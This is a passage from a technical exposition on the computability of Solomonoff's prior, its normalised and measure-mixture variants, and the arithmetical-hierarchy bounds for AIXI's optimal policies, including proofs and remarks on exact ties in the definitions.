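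Leike and Hutter state as a lemma that the sum of two Δn-computable functions is Δn-computable. The example contradicts this for *n* = 1 under their definition of "Δn-computable", and giving program *e* a suitable halting oracle yields a counterexample at each higher level. The lemma is correct for functions that programs with the appropriate oracle can approximate.

### Exact ties

In both examples, the trouble occurs only where f(x) equals q. If f(x) is 0.5 and q is 0.4, a good enough approximation shows that they differ. If both are 0.5, better estimates keep reducing how far apart they could be but never show that they are equal.

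The table shows how the two definitions differ. Each condition on comparisons in the third column holds exactly when the approximating program beside it exists.

| Term | Outputs φ(x, *k*) as *k* grows | Equivalent condition | Leike and Hutter's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimable | stay within 1/*k* of f(x) | f(x) > q and f(x) < q are both Σ1 | f(x) > q is Δ1 |
| Lower semicomputable | rise to f(x) | f(x) > q is Σ1 | f(x) > q is Σ1 |
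| Upper semicomputable | fall to f(x) | f(x) < q is Σ1 | f(x) > q is Π1 |
| Limit computable | converge to f(x) | f(x) > q and f(x) < q are both Σ2 | f(x) > q is Δ2 |

A machine can use upper bounds to confirm that f(x) < q. Leike and Hutter's condition for upper semicomputable functions requires that a machine can confirm f(x) ≤ q, including when f(x) = q. If no value of f is rational, f(x) never equals q, and the last two columns agree. They also agree for all lower semicomputable functions, because whenever f(x) > q, a lower bound above q appears and proves it. In the other three rows, Leike and Hutter's condition is stricter.

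The last row follows from the limit lemma. If the outputs converge to f(x), then f(x) > q exactly when, for some rational r > q, every output after some stage is at least r. This is a Σ2 condition, and the one for f(x) < q is similar. Conversely, if both comparisons are Σ2, a machine with a halting oracle can list the rationals on each side of f(x), so it can estimate f(x) to any precision. By the lemma, an ordinary program can guess each of these estimates so that the guesses eventually settle. If the program always outputs a number consistent with as many of its current guesses as possible, starting from the coarsest, its outputs converge to f(x).

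Turing met the same problem when he first defined a computable real number as one whose binary digits a machine can write down, and he published a correction in 1937. As Avigad and Brattka explain, if a program's estimates begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, later estimates may be slightly above or below 1/2, so we can't safely name even the first digit. For a single number, the choice of definition makes no difference. If the number is rational, some program has it built in and compares it with q directly, and if it is irrational, every comparison ends after enough digits.

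One program must handle every number in a sequence, and it can't always determine whether a given number is rational. The usual proof that approximations yield a decision procedure for comparisons begins by deciding this, so it is non-uniform, as *Classical consequences of continuous choice principles from intuitionistic analysis* (2012) points out. Mostowski proved that the sequences of reals with uniformly decidable comparisons are a strict subset of those that a program can approximate to any precision. A function from strings to real numbers is a sequence of reals, since one can number the strings.

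The difficulty remains even when every value is rational. *Nearly Computable Real Numbers* (2023) proves that some sequences of rationals are computable as sequences of reals but not as sequences of rationals. One example is the function that returns 2⁻ᵗ if a program halts after t steps and 0 if it never halts. If we could compute its values as exact fractions, we could tell which are 0, and so which programs never halt.

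Ties also affect a formula that Leike and Hutter give for conditional probabilities. It expresses "the quotient is greater than q" as "for every *l* there is a *k* such that the *k*th lower bound on the numerator, divided by the *l*th lower bound on the denominator, is greater than q". The formula is correct whenever the quotient differs from q, but it can fail when they are equal. Suppose the numerator and denominator are both 1, and each is approximated by the lower bounds 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each bound is smaller than the next, so the formula is true for q = 1, although the quotient is exactly 1.

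Leike's 2016 thesis keeps the definition in terms of f(x) > q, as do Leike and Hutter (2017) in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, the preprint of their 2018 journal article. In a footnote, they add that the results also hold for "a slightly different definition of computability" and cite a 2016 master's thesis by Manlio Valenti, but they don't state the other definition. The preprint's proof of the lemma on sums, which covers only *n* > 1, uses approximating programs.

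The choice matters most for negative results, since a function could fail Leike and Hutter's test for limit computability only because of ties. Their proof that one variant of Solomonoff's prior is not limit computable avoids this problem. If a program could approximate the variant, it could be used to decide, in the limit, a set that is not limit computable. For each number *n*, the difference between two of the approximated values converges to 0 if *n* is outside the set, and to a known distance from 0 if *n* is in it. Comparing the difference with half that distance eventually gives the right answer every time, because neither limit lies on the threshold.

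## Why can Solomonoff's prior be approximated only from below?

Solomonoff's prior assigns each finite string *x* a probability *M*(*x*), which is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with *x* when its input is random bits. Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964 as a way to predict a sequence without knowing what kind of process generates it, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. The conditional probability that the symbol *a* comes next after *x* is *M*(*xa*)/*M*(*x*).

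An algorithm can find lower bounds that converge to M(x) by running the machine's programs and noting which have printed x. No algorithm can find upper bounds that converge to M(x), because a program that has not yet printed x may still print it later.

### Random programs

The definition uses a monotone machine, which reads its input one bit at a time, writes its output one symbol at a time and never erases anything. It may write forever or stop writing after finitely many symbols.

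A string of bits p is a program for x if reading p is enough to make the machine print x (and perhaps more), while reading only a part of p is not. Random bits begin with p with probability 2^−|p|, where |p| is the length of p. Therefore

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p for x.

A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the contribution, so strings with short programs have high prior probability. The condition about parts of p prevents double counting. If the machine prints x after reading the bits 10, it also prints x on inputs that begin with 100 or 101, but the term for 10 already counts those inputs.

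With two symbols, M(x) can be greater than M(x0) + M(x1). The difference is the probability that the machine prints x and then nothing more, which is why M is a semimeasure and not a measure.

### A machine with five programs

A toy machine shows how the lower bounds behave. It has only five programs and writes at most one symbol per step.

| Program | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | prints 1s forever |
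| 10 | 1/4 | prints a 1, then 0s forever |
| 110 | 1/8 | calculates for 100 steps, then prints 1s forever |
| 1110 | 1/16 | calculates for 1,000 steps, prints 11, then loops without printing |
| 1111 | 1/16 | prints a 1, then looks for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture; if it finds one, prints 1s forever |

To approximate M(11), we run all five programs in parallel and add each program's weight once its output begins with 11. The total so far is a lower bound on M(11). It is 0 after one step, 1/2 after two, 5/8 after 102 and 11/16 after 1,002.

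Program 10 printed a 0 as its second symbol, so it can never contribute to M(11), which is therefore at most 3/4. If the conjecture has a counterexample, the true value is 3/4 and the lower bound will eventually rise to it. If there is no counterexample, the true value is 11/16 and the lower bound is already exact, but running the program for longer will never show this. A mathematician might prove the conjecture, which would lower the upper bound to 11/16. But a universal machine has programs for all searches of this kind, and no algorithm can identify all those that never end.

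A universal machine also has infinitely many programs, so the algorithm has to introduce them gradually. At stage *k*, it runs the machine on every string of up to *k* bits for *k* steps and lists the strings that have made it print x. It removes any string that extends another on the list, then sums 2^−|p| over the remaining strings p. The sum never falls from one stage to the next, because the set of inputs known to produce x only grows. Every program for x is eventually listed, so the sums converge to M(x).

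### The less probable symbol, every time

The algorithm shows that M is lower semicomputable, but leaves open the possibility that another algorithm could estimate M to any desired precision. Leike and Hutter rule this out by constructing a sequence that makes the predictions fail. The version of their proof below uses only estimates, so exact ties cause no difficulty.

If a program p prints the infinite sequence z, it prints every finite prefix of z, so M gives each prefix, however long, a probability of at least 2^−|p|.

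Now assume that M is estimable. Every string has some program, so M(x) is never 0, and we can estimate the conditional probabilities too. We construct z one symbol at a time by estimating the conditional probabilities of 0 and 1 to within 0.1 and appending the symbol with the lower estimate, or 0 if the estimates are equal. The two true probabilities sum to at most 1, so the probability of the chosen symbol is at most 0.6. After *t* steps, the prior probability of the string is at most 0.6ᵗ.

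But this construction is an algorithm, so some program p prints z. The probability of z's first t symbols therefore never falls below 2^−|p|, although its upper bound, 0.6ᵗ, tends to 0. If p has 1,000 bits, the two bounds contradict each other from the 1,357th symbol on. So M is not estimable. An algorithm can compute lower bounds that converge to M, and M would be estimable if an algorithm could also compute converging upper bounds, so no algorithm can compute such upper bounds.

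Lower bounds alone are not enough to construct z. If the current bounds are 0.3 for a 0 and 0.2 for a 1, the bound for a 1 may later rise to 0.6, so the symbol that seemed less probable is actually more probable. A machine with a halting oracle can construct such a sequence because it can estimate M. Predictions based on M never give the next symbol of that sequence a probability above 0.6.

### Putnam's argument against a universal method

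Hilary Putnam had used the same idea in 1963, two years before his paper on trial-and-error predicates. He directed it at the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which he read as a search for a formal method of learning from experience. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates the argument in terms of two requirements. The method should eventually predict every computable sequence correctly, and it should itself be computable.

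No method meets both requirements. Given a computable method, we can compute a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The method never converges to the correct predictions on this sequence, although the sequence is computable. Putnam's own proof was more involved, according to Sterkenburg, but it also used the method to construct a sequence on which that method fails.

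M meets the first requirement. The prior probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, and each factor of 1/2 or less at least halves the product. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, the product never falls below 2^−100, so the correct next symbol has a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so the probability of the correct symbol tends to 1.

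A similar result holds for random sequences. Let μ be a computable probability measure and K(μ) the length of its shortest program. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared error in predicting the probability of a 1, summed over all steps, is at most K(μ) · ln √2. For a measure whose shortest program is 100 bits long, this bound is about 35. Because the sum is finite even for an endless sequence, the errors tend to 0.

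### A class that contains its own mixture

To predict sequences from computable measures, we can average those measures without using semimeasures. There are only countably many computable measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, so we can give them positive weights that sum to 1 and form the mixture w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …. This mixture dominates each measure in the list, meaning it is at least a fixed positive multiple of that measure on every string. Dominance is enough for the predictions to converge.

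The mixture cannot be a computable measure. If it were, we could use it to construct a computable sequence z whose beginnings have mixture probabilities that tend to 0, as we did with M. The measure that gives z probability 1 is also computable, so the mixture would have to dominate it, which is impossible. The same proof shows that no computable measure dominates all the others.

The underlying difficulty is that no algorithm can list programs for all the computable measures and nothing else. The same is true of the computable functions on the natural numbers that are defined everywhere. If an algorithm could list them as f₀, f₁, f₂, …, then g(*n*) = fₙ(*n*) + 1 would also be computable and defined everywhere, yet it would differ from every function on the list. An algorithm can list all the computable functions, including those undefined on some inputs, by listing all programs. This leads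 to no contradiction, because g(*n*) can then be undefined too.

Semimeasures allow the same solution for probabilities. An algorithm can list all monotone machines, including those that sometimes stop writing. The output probabilities of each machine form a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Levin and Alexander Zvonkin proved in 1970 that every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises in this way. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to combine them. The first is to add the semimeasures with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The second is to build a universal machine that reads *e* 1s followed by a 0, then runs machine *e* on the remaining bits.

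Whether Solomonoff's prior M is defined as a mixture of lower semicomputable semimeasures or through a universal machine, it is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, because adding lower bounds on the parts gives a lower bound on the whole. Sterkenburg writes that *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) and his own later work establish that the two definitions give the same class of priors. M also dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν. If the universal machine needs *c* extra bits to imitate the machine for ν, then M(x) ≥ 2^−*c* ν(x) for every x.

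Sterkenburg expresses this advantage in terms of logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. On any string, even one from an uncomputable source, the total loss of M exceeds that of ν by at most *c* bits.

Not every class of semimeasures has an element that dominates all the others. In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) defines seven classes of measures and semimeasures by how an algorithm can approximate them. For each of the 49 ordered pairs of classes, he asks whether the first contains an element that dominates every element of the second. Solomonoff's prior M is the standard example of a dominating element.

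### Why predictions are harder than the prior

Predictions use the quotient M(xa)/M(x). Because both terms are approximated from below, the approximations to the quotient converge but may move both up and down. Conditional M is therefore limit computable, or Δ2, while M itself is Σ1.

Some quotients of lower semicomputable functions are also lower semicomputable, so showing that conditional M is not requires a separate proof. Leike and Hutter gave a complicated proof in 2015. Their 2017 preprint replaces it with a shorter proof by Sterkenburg, which also constructs a sequence.

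Suppose an algorithm could compute converging lower bounds on the conditional probability of a 1 after any string. Starting from the empty string, we look for a number of 1s after which the probability of another 1 is greater than 1/2, trying all numbers in parallel until one of the lower bounds passes 1/2. The search must succeed, because the sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable, and on such a sequence the probability of a 1 tends to 1. We then write that many 1s followed by a 0, and repeat from there.

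The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s. Each 0 had a conditional probability below 1/2 when we wrote it. But if a program p prints the sequence, such 0s can occur at most |p| times, which is a contradiction.

This proof needs only a lower bound on one probability. The earlier proof chose the *less* probable symbol by comparing two probabilities, which requires estimates of both. Here, a lower bound above 1/2 on the probability of a 1 is enough to show that a 0 is less probable.

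Conditional M is not upper semicomputable either. The conditional probability of x given the empty string, which has prior probability 1, is M(x), and we already know that no computable sequence of upper bounds converges to M.

### Is Solomonoff induction a universal method?

Sterkenburg concludes from these results that there can be no universal prediction method. M dominates a class to which it belongs, but it does not thereby escape Putnam's argument, because the class consists of semimeasures and a predictor is a rule that gives conditional probabilities. M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable, so the predictor is less computable than the semimeasure it comes from.

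Putnam's two requirements still conflict if we accept all limit computable predictors as legitimate methods. A machine with a halting oracle can estimate any one of these predictors and construct a sequence on which that predictor fails. The sequence is limit computable, and so is a predictor that has the sequence built in. Sterkenburg points out that the two diagonal proofs, for computable and for semicomputable predictors, rule out every level of the arithmetical hierarchy once the machines have suitable oracles.

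Being able to approximate the predictions is not enough either, because anyone who has to make a prediction must stop improving the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, a computer cannot carry out the method as a whole.

Sterkenburg's conclusion depends on requiring a universal method to be one of the methods it competes with. Without this requirement, M is still reliable for every computable measure, and Putnam's argument doesn't contradict that. Sterkenburg grants this, but asks why anyone would then prefer M to the plain mixture of all computable measures, which is a true measure and rests on a simpler assumption about the data.

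Computability gives no reason to prefer M for prediction, because a suitable mixture of the computable measures is also limit computable. With a halting oracle, a machine can check in turn whether a program gives each estimate that a measure requires. If an estimate is missing, or if the estimates do not fit any measure, the machine extends the earlier ones to a computable measure by a fixed rule. Every program then yields a computable measure, and every computable measure appears at least once. The machine can therefore estimate the weighted sum and its conditional probabilities. Unlike this mixture, M itself is lower semicomputable, before any division to get conditional probabilities.

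### Three variants of the prior

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with the probability that M loses when programs stop writing. Solomonoff's normalization, Mnorm, redistributes it at each step. It gives the empty string probability 1, and divides the probability of each string among its extensions in proportion to their values under M:

Mnorm(x*a*) = Mnorm(x) · M(x*a*) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

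The measure mixture M̄, which Leike and Hutter trace to a 1983 paper by Péter Gács, counts only programs that write forever. M̄(x) is the limit, as *n* grows, of the sum of M over all strings that extend x by *n* symbols. A program that stops writing drops out of the sum once *n* is large enough. Some random inputs lead to finite output, so M̄(empty string) is below 1. Dividing M̄ by this total gives the normalized measure mixture, M̄norm.

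The toy machine shows how the variants differ. Suppose the conjecture is true, so program 1111 prints a single 1 and searches forever. After the string 1, M gives probability 11/16 to another 1 and 4/16 to a 0, and loses the remaining 1/16. Mnorm rescales these probabilities to 11/15 and 4/15. The measure mixture M̄ also excludes program 1110, which prints only 11. This leaves weights of 5/8 for 11 and 1/4 for 10, so the conditional probabilities are 5/7 and 2/7. M̄norm gives the same conditional probabilities as M̄ because the constant cancels.

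Leike and Hutter place the four functions and their conditional versions as follows.

| Function | Probability of x | Conditional probability of y after x |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| Mnorm | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| M̄ | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 |
| M̄norm | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 |

The Δ2 and Δ3 entries all involve a division. They are correct as claims that a program can approximate the value, with a halting oracle for Δ3. If they are read as classifying the comparison "greater than q", they may fail when the value equals q exactly.

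Mnorm is Δ2 because it is built from quotients of values of M. Since it is a measure, converging bounds from either side would be enough to estimate it. But Mnorm is at least as large as M on every string, so the proof with the less probable symbol applies to it too and rules out such estimates. The same inequality ensures that Mnorm predicts as well as M in the sense of Solomonoff's theorem. Normalizing M, rather than discarding programs, therefore gives a true probability measure that is still limit computable.

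### The cost of discarding finite output

We can include a program in M(x) as soon as we see it print x, but to include it in M̄(x) we have to know that it will keep printing forever, which means that *for every* length *n* *there is* a step by which it has printed *n* symbols. This condition has two quantifiers and is as hard to decide as whether a program halts on every input.

A machine with a halting oracle can approximate M̄(x), but only from above. For each *n*, the sum of M over all extensions of x by *n* symbols is lower semicomputable, so the machine can estimate it. These sums never increase as *n* grows, because longer extensions can only exclude programs. They are therefore upper bounds that converge to M̄(x), which makes M̄ a Π2 function. An ordinary computer, by contrast, approximates M from below.

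Leike and Hutter prove that M̄ is not limit computable by building a universal machine in which certain programs encode a set that is Π2 but not Δ2. Any such set works. One example is the set A of numbers *n* for which program *n* halts on every input. For each *n*, let pₙ be a program that prints *n* + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program *n* on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing a 0 after each run halts and before starting the next. Its output is infinite exactly if *n* is in A.

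The new machine U′ takes an existing universal machine U and treats its input in one of three ways:

- If the input begins with *n* + 1 ones and a zero, U′ runs pₙ.
- If the input begins with 00, U′ runs U on the remaining bits.
- If the input begins with 01, U′ runs U on the remaining bits and swaps 0 and 1 in the output.

Because of the last two rules, the programs of U contribute equally to any string and its mirror image, in which 0s and 1s are swapped. The mirror image of *n* + 1 ones followed by a zero is *n* + 1 zeros followed by a one. When we subtract M̄ of the second string from M̄ of the first, the contributions from U cancel. Of the added programs, only pₙ prints the first string, and none prints the second. The difference is therefore 2^−(*n*+2), the weight of pₙ, if *n* is in A, and 0 otherwise.

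If some program could approximate M̄ in the limit, we could decide A in the limit by comparing this difference with 2^−(*n*+3). But A is not Δ2, so no such program exists.

The proof also works for M̄norm, because dividing by a number less than 1 makes the difference larger. Since M̄norm is a measure, converging bounds from one side would again give estimates, this time with a halting oracle. M̄norm is therefore neither Σ2 nor Π2. The conditional version of M̄ is no easier, because conditioning on the empty string turns M̄ into M̄norm.

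### Does the choice of universal machine matter?

The results for M and Mnorm hold for every universal machine, but the proofs that M̄ and M̄norm are not limit computable depend on the symmetry of U′, which makes the other programs' contributions cancel. Leike and Hutter asked in 2015 whether these lower bounds hold for all universal machines, and expected that they do. Their 2017 preprint still lists the question as open.

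A theorem in Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016), *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, implies that M̄ is not limit computable. M̄(empty string) is the probability that a universal monotone machine writes forever on random input. The theorem shows that, for every universal machine, this number is random relative to the halting problem. This means that no machine with a halting oracle can list, for each *i*, intervals of total length at most 2^−*i* that contain the number. If such a machine could estimate the number to any precision, it could list a single short interval around each estimate, so the number is not limit computable.

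The proof by Barmpalias and colleagues starts with a set V of strings that a machine with a halting oracle can list, chosen so that the probability that a random input begins with a member of V is random in this sense. They then design a monotone machine N that writes forever exactly on the inputs that do not begin with a member of V. A universal machine imitates N after reading some fixed code word of *c* bits, so its probability of writing forever is 2^−*c* times that of N, plus the contribution from all other inputs. A machine with a halting oracle can compute upper bounds that converge to each of these two terms. The first term is random, and by a theorem that goes back to Osvald Demuth in 1975, its sum with another number of this kind is also random. The proof therefore doesn't need a specially chosen universal machine.

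"Universal" here means that for every monotone machine there is a code word after which the universal machine behaves exactly like that machine. Looser definitions can give different results. For example, Barmpalias and colleagues mention a machine that is optimal for measuring the lengths of shortest programs but has a rational halting probability.

The value of M̄(empty string) also depends strongly on the machine. For some pairs of universal machines, neither value can be computed even from all the digits of the other. By contrast, the halting probabilities of universal machines can all be computed from one another.

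The theorem does not settle the question for M̄norm, whose value at the empty string is 1 for every machine, or for the conditional version of M̄, which equals the conditional version of M̄norm. For these two, Leike and Hutter's lower bounds cover only specially built machines such as U′.

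## Where does AIXI sit in the arithmetical hierarchy?

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. It plans its actions with a version of Solomonoff's prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence defined as the expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition.

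AIXI's exact level in the hierarchy depends on how we define the value of a policy, how far ahead the agent plans and which universal machine supplies the prior. With an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value, AIXI is Δ4, and for some universal machines it is Π2-hard.

### Agents and environments

An agent and an environment interact in steps. At step *t* the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

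An environment ν gives the probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) of each series of percepts if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. These probabilities must not depend on later actions. Leike and Hutter consider all environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. In these environments, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1, because a program may stop producing percepts. When that happens, we can say the environment ends.

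The double bar means that ν does not predict the agent's actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such a function is therefore not a semimeasure over whole histories. With two possible actions, for example, the percepts after each action have a total probability of up to 1, so the total over both actions can be as high as 2.

The universal mixture ξ is the counterpart of Solomonoff's prior M for environments that respond to actions. It is the sum of all the environments ν, each multiplied by a positive weight w(ν) that is larger for simpler environments. The weights sum to at most 1. Like M, ξ is lower semicomputable, so it is itself one of the environments in the sum. This holds when each environment's program approximates the probability of the whole series of percepts. Leike and Hutter point out in their 2017 preprint that ξ would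 not be lower semicomputable if the programs instead approximated the probability of the next percept given the history.

AINU is the agent that acts optimally in a given environment ν. If ν is a probability measure, so that the environment never ends, the agent is called AIMU. AIXI acts optimally in ξ, which is not a measure, so it is a special case of AINU but not of AIMU. An upper bound that holds for AINU in every environment therefore also holds for AIXI, but a lower bound may not, since it may come from an environment very unlike ξ.

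To compare policies, we also need to weigh rewards at different times. A discount function gives each step *t* a weight γₜ ≥ 0, where the weights have a finite sum. Let Γₜ be the sum of the weights from step *t* on. With an infinite horizon, Γₜ is always positive, for example when the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With a fixed lifetime *m*, the weight is 1 up to step *m* and 0 afterwards.

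### A value that counts only endless histories

Hutter's 2005 textbook defines the value of a policy after a history h of *t* − 1 steps as

(1/Γₜ) · lim Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(eₜ…eₘ | h), as *m* → ∞.

The sum runs over all percept sequences from step *t* to step *m*, and the policy supplies the actions. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. The optimal value V*(h) is the highest value any policy attains after h.

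For each *m*, the sum includes only histories that last until step *m*. If the environment ends at step 1,000, the sum for any later *m* excludes that history and all the rewards in it, even those received before the end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while β gives a reward of 0.01 and then a reward of 0 at every step after that, forever. The iterative value of α is 0, so an agent that maximizes this value chooses β.

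The recursive value, a later alternative, also counts rewards that come before the end. The two definitions agree for AIMU, whose environment never ends, but differ for AIXI. It is debatable whether the missing probability in ξ should be interpreted as a chance of death, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the two coincide.

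### Why the lifetime must be an input

AIXI is trivially computable for any fixed lifetime. With two actions, four percepts and a lifetime of three steps, the agent has to act after the empty history, 8 one-step histories and 64 two-step histories. An optimal policy is therefore a table of 73 actions, since actions after the third step don't affect its value. Some program contains a correct table, just as some program correctly answers, for every n, whether π contains a run of n 7s.

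Leike and Hutter therefore classify the function that maps a lifetime *m* and a history to an action. A program for this function would have to give a correct table for every *m*. The difficulty doesn't arise with an infinite horizon, because a single policy already covers infinitely many histories.

### Counting the quantifiers in the optimal value

Let f(*m*) be the largest sum of rewards times probabilities that a policy can achieve over the histories that last until step *m*. Here we use the probability of the whole series of percepts, including those in h. Multiplying by Γₜ and the probability of h turns "V*(h) exceeds *q*" into

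lim f(*m*) > *q′*, where *q′* = *q* · Γₜ · (probability of h).

For fixed *m*, f(*m*) is lower semicomputable, because it combines finitely many lower semicomputable probabilities by adding them, multiplying them by rewards and taking maxima. So there are computable lower bounds φ(*m*, *k*) that rise to f(*m*) as *k* grows. The right-hand side is also lower semicomputable, with lower bounds ψ(*l*) that rise to *q′*. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper expresses the inequality as

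∀*l* ∀*m*₀ ∃*m* ≥ *m*₀ ∃*k* φ(*m*, *k*) > ψ(*l*).

Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge, so this is a Π2 formula.

Like the formula for conditional probabilities, it can wrongly come out true when the value equals *q*. Leike keeps this version in his thesis. The 2017 preprint starts from the opposite inequality, after Manlio Valenti pointed out a problem in the proof. It expresses "the optimal value is below *q*" as

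∃*l* ∃*m*₀ ∀*m* ≥ *m*₀ ∀*k* φ(*m*, *k*) < ψ(*l*),

which is a Σ2 formula. If we choose bounds ψ(*l*) that keep rising, this formula is exact.

A machine with a halting oracle can therefore approximate the optimal value from above. For each *m*, it computes the value as if every history that lasts until step *m* continued forever and brought the maximum reward at every later step. This upper bound never rises as *m* grows, because further steps can only reveal rewards below the maximum or histories that end. The bounds converge to the optimal value because the total weight of the rewards after step *m* tends to 0. Gács's measure mixture M̄ is Π2 for the same reason, since in both cases a program's contribution depends on whether it produces output forever.

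When the lifetime *m* is fixed, the quantifiers over *m* and *m*₀ disappear. The optimal value is then a quotient of two lower semicomputable functions, so an ordinary program can approximate it in the limit, which places it in Δ2.

### Ties between actions

To act optimally, an agent must compare the values of its possible actions, but estimates can never confirm that two values are exactly equal. Either action is acceptable in a tie, but the agent has to choose one, so Leike and Hutter rank the actions in a fixed order. The policy takes action *a* if *a* is strictly better than every action ranked above it and at least as good as every action ranked below it. If the value function is Δn, "strictly better" is a Σn condition and "at least as good" is a Πn condition. The policy's definition combines both conditions, so the policy is Δn+1.

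The following upper bounds hold for all the agents. With an infinite horizon, the optimal value is Π2, and therefore Δ3, and an optimal policy is Δ4. With a fixed lifetime, the value is Δ2 and the policy is Δ3.

AIMU shows most clearly the difficulty that ties between actions add, because its environment never ends. A lower semicomputable measure is estimable, and if the discount function is computable, so is the total weight of the distant rewards that an estimate leaves out. An ordinary program can therefore estimate the optimal value to any precision, but exact optimality can still be uncomputable. Suppose an environment first shows a random number *e* of 1s, followed by a 0. The agent then pulls one of two levers, and the environment runs program *e*, one step at a time. The agent receives a reward of 1 only if it pulled the left lever and the program halts with output 0, or it pulled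 the right lever and the program halts with output 1.

An optimal policy must choose the lever that will bring the reward, if either will. No computable policy always does so. For any computable policy, the recursion theorem provides a program that computes which lever the policy pulls when given that program's own number, then halts with the output that rewards the other lever. This holds however the policy breaks ties. A limit computable policy can always choose correctly by guessing "left" until program *e* outputs 1, and "right" from then on.

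An agent that only has to come within some ε of the optimal value does not need to determine whether two actions are exactly tied, so it avoids the extra level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

### The bounds for the iterative definition

Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper gives these bounds for optimal policies under the iterative definition.

| Agent | Infinite horizon | Fixed lifetime |
|---|---|---|
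| AINU | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AIXI | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Σ1-hard |
| AIMU | Δ2 | Δ2 |

The upper bounds for AINU and AIXI are the same because they come from the same proof. All of them are Δ levels, because a policy that is Σn or Πn is also Δn. There are only finitely many actions, so a machine that can confirm which action a policy takes can also rule out the others.

The lower bounds for AINU hold in environments that Leike and Hutter built to prove them, and those for AIXI hold for universal machines that they built. The table gives no lower bound for AIMU, but the two-lever environment shows that we cannot lower its upper bound from Δ2 to Δ1 in general.

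In terms of oracles, the upper and lower bounds for AINU match at 0‴ with an infinite horizon and at 0″ with a fixed lifetime. The bounds for AIXI are one jump apart in both cases. They are 0″ and 0‴ with an infinite horizon, and 0′ and 0″ with a fixed lifetime.

### No universal machine makes AIXI computable

One lower bound holds for every universal machine. Suppose that for some machine a computable policy π is optimal in ξ. We can define an environment μ that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows π, and a reward of 1 at the first deviation and every later step. Since π is computable, so is μ, and ξ includes it with some positive weight *w*.

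If the agent follows π in this environment, its rewards are all 0. Because μ gives this series of rewards probability 1, the weight of μ never falls below *w*. In μ, deviating from π brings the maximum reward forever, so the value of deviating under ξ is always at least *w*.

The value of continuing to follow π, however, tends to 0. Let pₜ be the probability under ξ that the first *t* rewards are all zero when the agent follows π. This probability never rises as *t* grows and never falls below *w*, so it converges to a positive limit. After *t* zeros, the probability that all later rewards will be zero is this limit divided by pₜ, and this ratio tends to 1 as *t* grows. At some step the expected reward from following π therefore falls below *w*. Deviating is better from then on, so π is not optimal in ξ.

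This argument is the agent version of Putnam's argument about prediction. It holds for both definitions of value because μ never ends. It also shows that AIXI is neither Σ1 nor Π1, since a policy at either level would be computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also contrasts ξ, which is lower semicomputable, with the agent, which is not.

Leike and Hutter extend the proof to fixed lifetimes by choosing a large enough *m*. But π depends on *m*, so μ does too, and the weight of μ may shrink as *m* grows. We can handle this by restricting the proof to lifetimes with short descriptions, such as 2 to the power 2ᵏ. The weight of μ then shrinks so slowly that a long-lived agent still has time to learn that following π earns no reward.

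### An environment that makes AINU Σ3-hard

Let A be any Σ3 set. There is then a computable relation S such that *n* is in A exactly when

∃*i* ∀*t* ∃*k* S(*n*, *i*, *t*, *k*).

Leike and Hutter want to construct an environment in which the agent's choice reveals whether *n* is in A. They start with a family of environments ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂, …, one for each possible *i*. Slightly simplified, ρᵢ works as follows.

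1. At each step, it tosses a fair coin and shows the agent a 1 or a 0, with no reward. The tosses stop at the first 0. Let *n* be the number of 1s before it.
2. The agent chooses α or β.
3. After α, the environment continues forever with no rewards.
4. After β, the program for ρᵢ searches for a *k* with S(*n*, *i*, *t*, *k*) before giving the *t*th reward. When it finds one, it gives a reward of 1 and moves on to *t* + 1. If there is no such *k*, the search never ends and the agent receives no further percepts.

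In ρᵢ, the iterative value of β is 1 if every search succeeds and 0 if any search fails, no matter how many rewards come before the first failure.

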